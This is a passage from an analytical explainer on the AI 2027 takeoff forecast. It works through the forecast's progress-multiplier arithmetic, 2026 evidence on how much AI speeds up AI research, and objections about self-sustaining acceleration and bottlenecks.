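| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5–10), or a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3–380) | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) |
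| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, which would put superintelligence in 2145. The forecast's median is April 2028.

The 4 years for the first gap come from judging several cases. The coder might already be good enough at research, might need new training environments, or might need a scientific advance. The later gaps come from a rule for diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI by the same amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that 10 years' worth of research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that 5 more would produce the superhuman one, multiplying the total by 1.5. The next gap is twice as wide, so the total has to be multiplied by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years' worth of research.

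Small changes in the inputs have large effects under this rule. If the superhuman researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the total would double, and the next gap would take 60 years instead of 19.

### From human-only time to calendar time

If the multiplier stayed constant, the calendar time would be the human-only time divided by the multiplier, so the first gap would take 4/5 = 0.8 years. But the AI systems improve as the company crosses the gap, so the multiplier rises.

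1. Let p be the progress made so far, measured in human-only years. It runs from 0 to L, the length of the gap.
2. In a short time dt, a company with multiplier v makes progress dp = v dt. Therefore dt = dp/v.
3. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, from v₀ at the start to v₁ at the end, so v(p) = v₀ × (v₁/v₀)^(p/L).
4. Adding up all the short times, which means integrating dp/v(p) from 0 to L, gives

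T = L × (1/v₀ − 1/v₁) / ln(v₁/v₀)

For the first gap, L is 4, v₀ is 5 and v₁ is 25. The time is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or about 0.4 years, half of what a constant multiplier of 5 would give.

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time, multiplier constant at its starting value | Calendar time, multiplier rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.80 years | 0.40 years |
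| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.76 years | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 years | 0.16 years |
| Total | 118 years | | 1.94 years | 0.85 years |

Adding the medians gives a total of about 10 months, compared with 13 in the published forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a Monte Carlo simulation that treated the human-only times as uncertain. As in the battery example, adding medians gives too early a date.

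A company would spend most of its time in each gap on the early part. The first half of the first gap would take about 0.27 of the 0.40 years, while the company's multiplier was still low.

Each gap takes more human-only years than the last but less calendar time, because the multipliers grow faster than the human-only times. With the same multipliers, human-only times of 4, 40 and 400 years would become calendar times of 0.40, 0.63 and 0.67 years, so each gap would take longer than the last. AI help alone therefore doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating.

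The formula also assumes that researchers benefit from every improvement immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another mathematical model, which includes the time needed to train, test and deploy an improved AI system before it speeds up research. With a delay of 3 months, the first gap would take about 0.6 years instead of 0.4. The delay could lengthen the later gaps by a larger proportion, because in the forecast, companies cross each of them in about two to four months.

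### How much the multipliers matter

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder on the product of several guesses. They thought coding would become about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They estimated that a company could gain a factor of 1.5 to 3 by concentrating its chips on the best project, 1.2 to 2 from smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from less waste and 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments. They also allowed for a small loss because copies of one system tend to miss the same things. The product was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

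The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt this was too high, so they used two estimates based on surveys instead. For one, they imagined researchers working 30 times as fast with the same chips, which left each with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers typically expected to work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth, which gives a speed-up of about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or a speed-up of nearly 8.) They then allowed for extra copies, greater skill and lost diversity, which brought this estimate to 26.

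The other estimate came from five current or former employees of AI companies. Their typical answer to a similar question was a speed-up of about 5, which became 24 after two adjustments. The agreement between 26 and 24 is less reassuring than it looks because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which is based on answers from eight of the forecasters' friends.

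The later multipliers are based on this one. The superintelligent researcher's is 10 times as high, and superintelligence's is 8 times as high as that, so an error in the 25 carries through to the end. The table keeps the human-only times fixed and changes only the multipliers.

| Multipliers | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.85 years |
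| All halved | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| 8 for the superhuman researcher, later ones in proportion | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 139 for the superhuman researcher, later ones in proportion | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Rising to 25, then constant | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Constant at 5 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 19 | 24 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% range for the estimate of 26 runs from 8 to 139, and across that range the total varies from about 4 months to 25. The total changes much more if the multiplier stops rising. The forecast is fast mostly because of the assumption that AI keeps getting better at research long after it has passed the best human researchers.

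The simulation left out uncertainty in the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. Its date ranges, though already very wide, should be wider. Including growth in computing power, which the simulation also left out, would make the dates earlier.

According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasters have since replaced this model with one that puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than before, in significant part because they assumed smaller speed-ups along the way.

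### How much AI speeds up research now

Many of the published figures come from AI companies or their staff. The figures in the table appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers.

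| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work per day of human work at OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 workdays | Self-reported by the company |
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Self-reported by the company |
| Productivity gain among Anthropic's staff, Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Self-reported by staff |
| Speed gain among Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | Up to 12 times | Self-reported by staff in informal polls |
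| Productivity gain among technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported by workers in a METR survey |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve, October 2026 | About 2 times (1.3–3) | Estimated by METR from the company's data |

Only the last figure measures the pace of AI progress. The others measure activity or individual productivity, and both can grow much faster than research does. An agent that spends three days on a dead end still adds three workdays to OpenAI's count. OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than its figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time.

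OpenAI's data also show that the agents still often need human direction. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This looks more like an early superhuman coder than an early superhuman AI researcher. The success rates are company data that outsiders can't readily check, and an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded.

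METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, followed 11 weeks of interviews and access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

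Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower than METR's, because METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card (a technical report on the model) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

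METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

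METR's figure covers all progress, including the part due to more computing power, so it can only be roughly converted to a progress multiplier. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to give 1.7 overall. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would put the multiplier between about 1.5 and 4, which is well above 1 but short of the 5 that the takeoff forecast gives the superhuman coder.

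### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

AI can speed up research without the process becoming self-sustaining. A company whose AI doubles its research pace once will keep that pace only if later systems bring further gains large enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the process self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

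Their calculation follows one trip around the loop. It measures AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort has brought about a 1% increase in efficiency.
2. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. To sustain the acceleration, those 0.065 points have to increase research effort by more than 1%. That works out at about 15% per point.

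To see whether AI helps that much, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Based on Anthropic's staff survey, they assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and made them 4 times as productive by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

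The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in step 1 lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and recent gains may be larger. If productivity had doubled over just the last 4 points, the current figure would be 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

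The futurist and author Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary of the dispute, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process, and that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet. He wrote in September, before METR published its evidence from unreleased models. That evidence weakens his claim about the overall pace, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding chips.

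### The bottleneck objection

If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, having AI write all the code instantly would barely speed up their research, because faster coding doesn't make chips run faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, work can't go more than 1/s times as fast if a share s of it can't be sped up. A comment in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies the law to AI research, where a share of 1% would limit the speed-up to 100 times. The takeoff forecast's multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 would need that share to be below 4%, 0.4% and 0.05%, respectively.

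Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that counting time misses the gains from choosing better experiments. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it. If AI chose experiments that were each three times as informative, research would advance three times as fast with the same number of experiments, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to 2. The people they surveyed thought that replacing a company's median researchers with its best would make progress about 3 times as fast just through better choice of experiments.

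This reply is sound but limited. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the superhuman researcher already includes a large penalty for scarce computing power, but the survey covers only differences between people. The forecast depends on the gains continuing far above the best human, and they call their argument for that highly speculative.

Another reply is that the milestones rule out bottlenecks in researchers' skills by definition. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the forecasters say their milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research ability, so a system that is poor at one essential task hasn't reached the milestone. The disagreement then moves from the multiplier to the human-only time, because the hardest task determines how long the gap takes. A commenter on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argues that humans would need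 3 to 10 years for the first gap, not 30. With the forecast's multipliers, 3 years of human work would take 0.3 calendar years, 10 would take 1, and 30 would take 3.

Computing power is harder to exclude by definition. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental computing have been inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. There is also evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in larger training runs. This matters for the takeoff forecast, which holds training compute fixed.

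Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI systems improved very quickly once they could combine persistence with great skill. According to Noahpinion, he thinks both fields contain many easy gains for a tireless researcher. The comparison is weaker for ideas that need a large training run to test, since a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

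The last gap raises a different problem, because superintelligence has to be good at everything, not just AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that many of the skills will transfer. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* objects that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that for most skills the data needed to practise don't exist. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow capabilities that are enough to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. If gathering the missing data took 3 years of work in hospitals, factories and offices, however high the multiplier, and couldn't start until the rest was done, the total in the worked example would rise from 0.85 years to 3.85.
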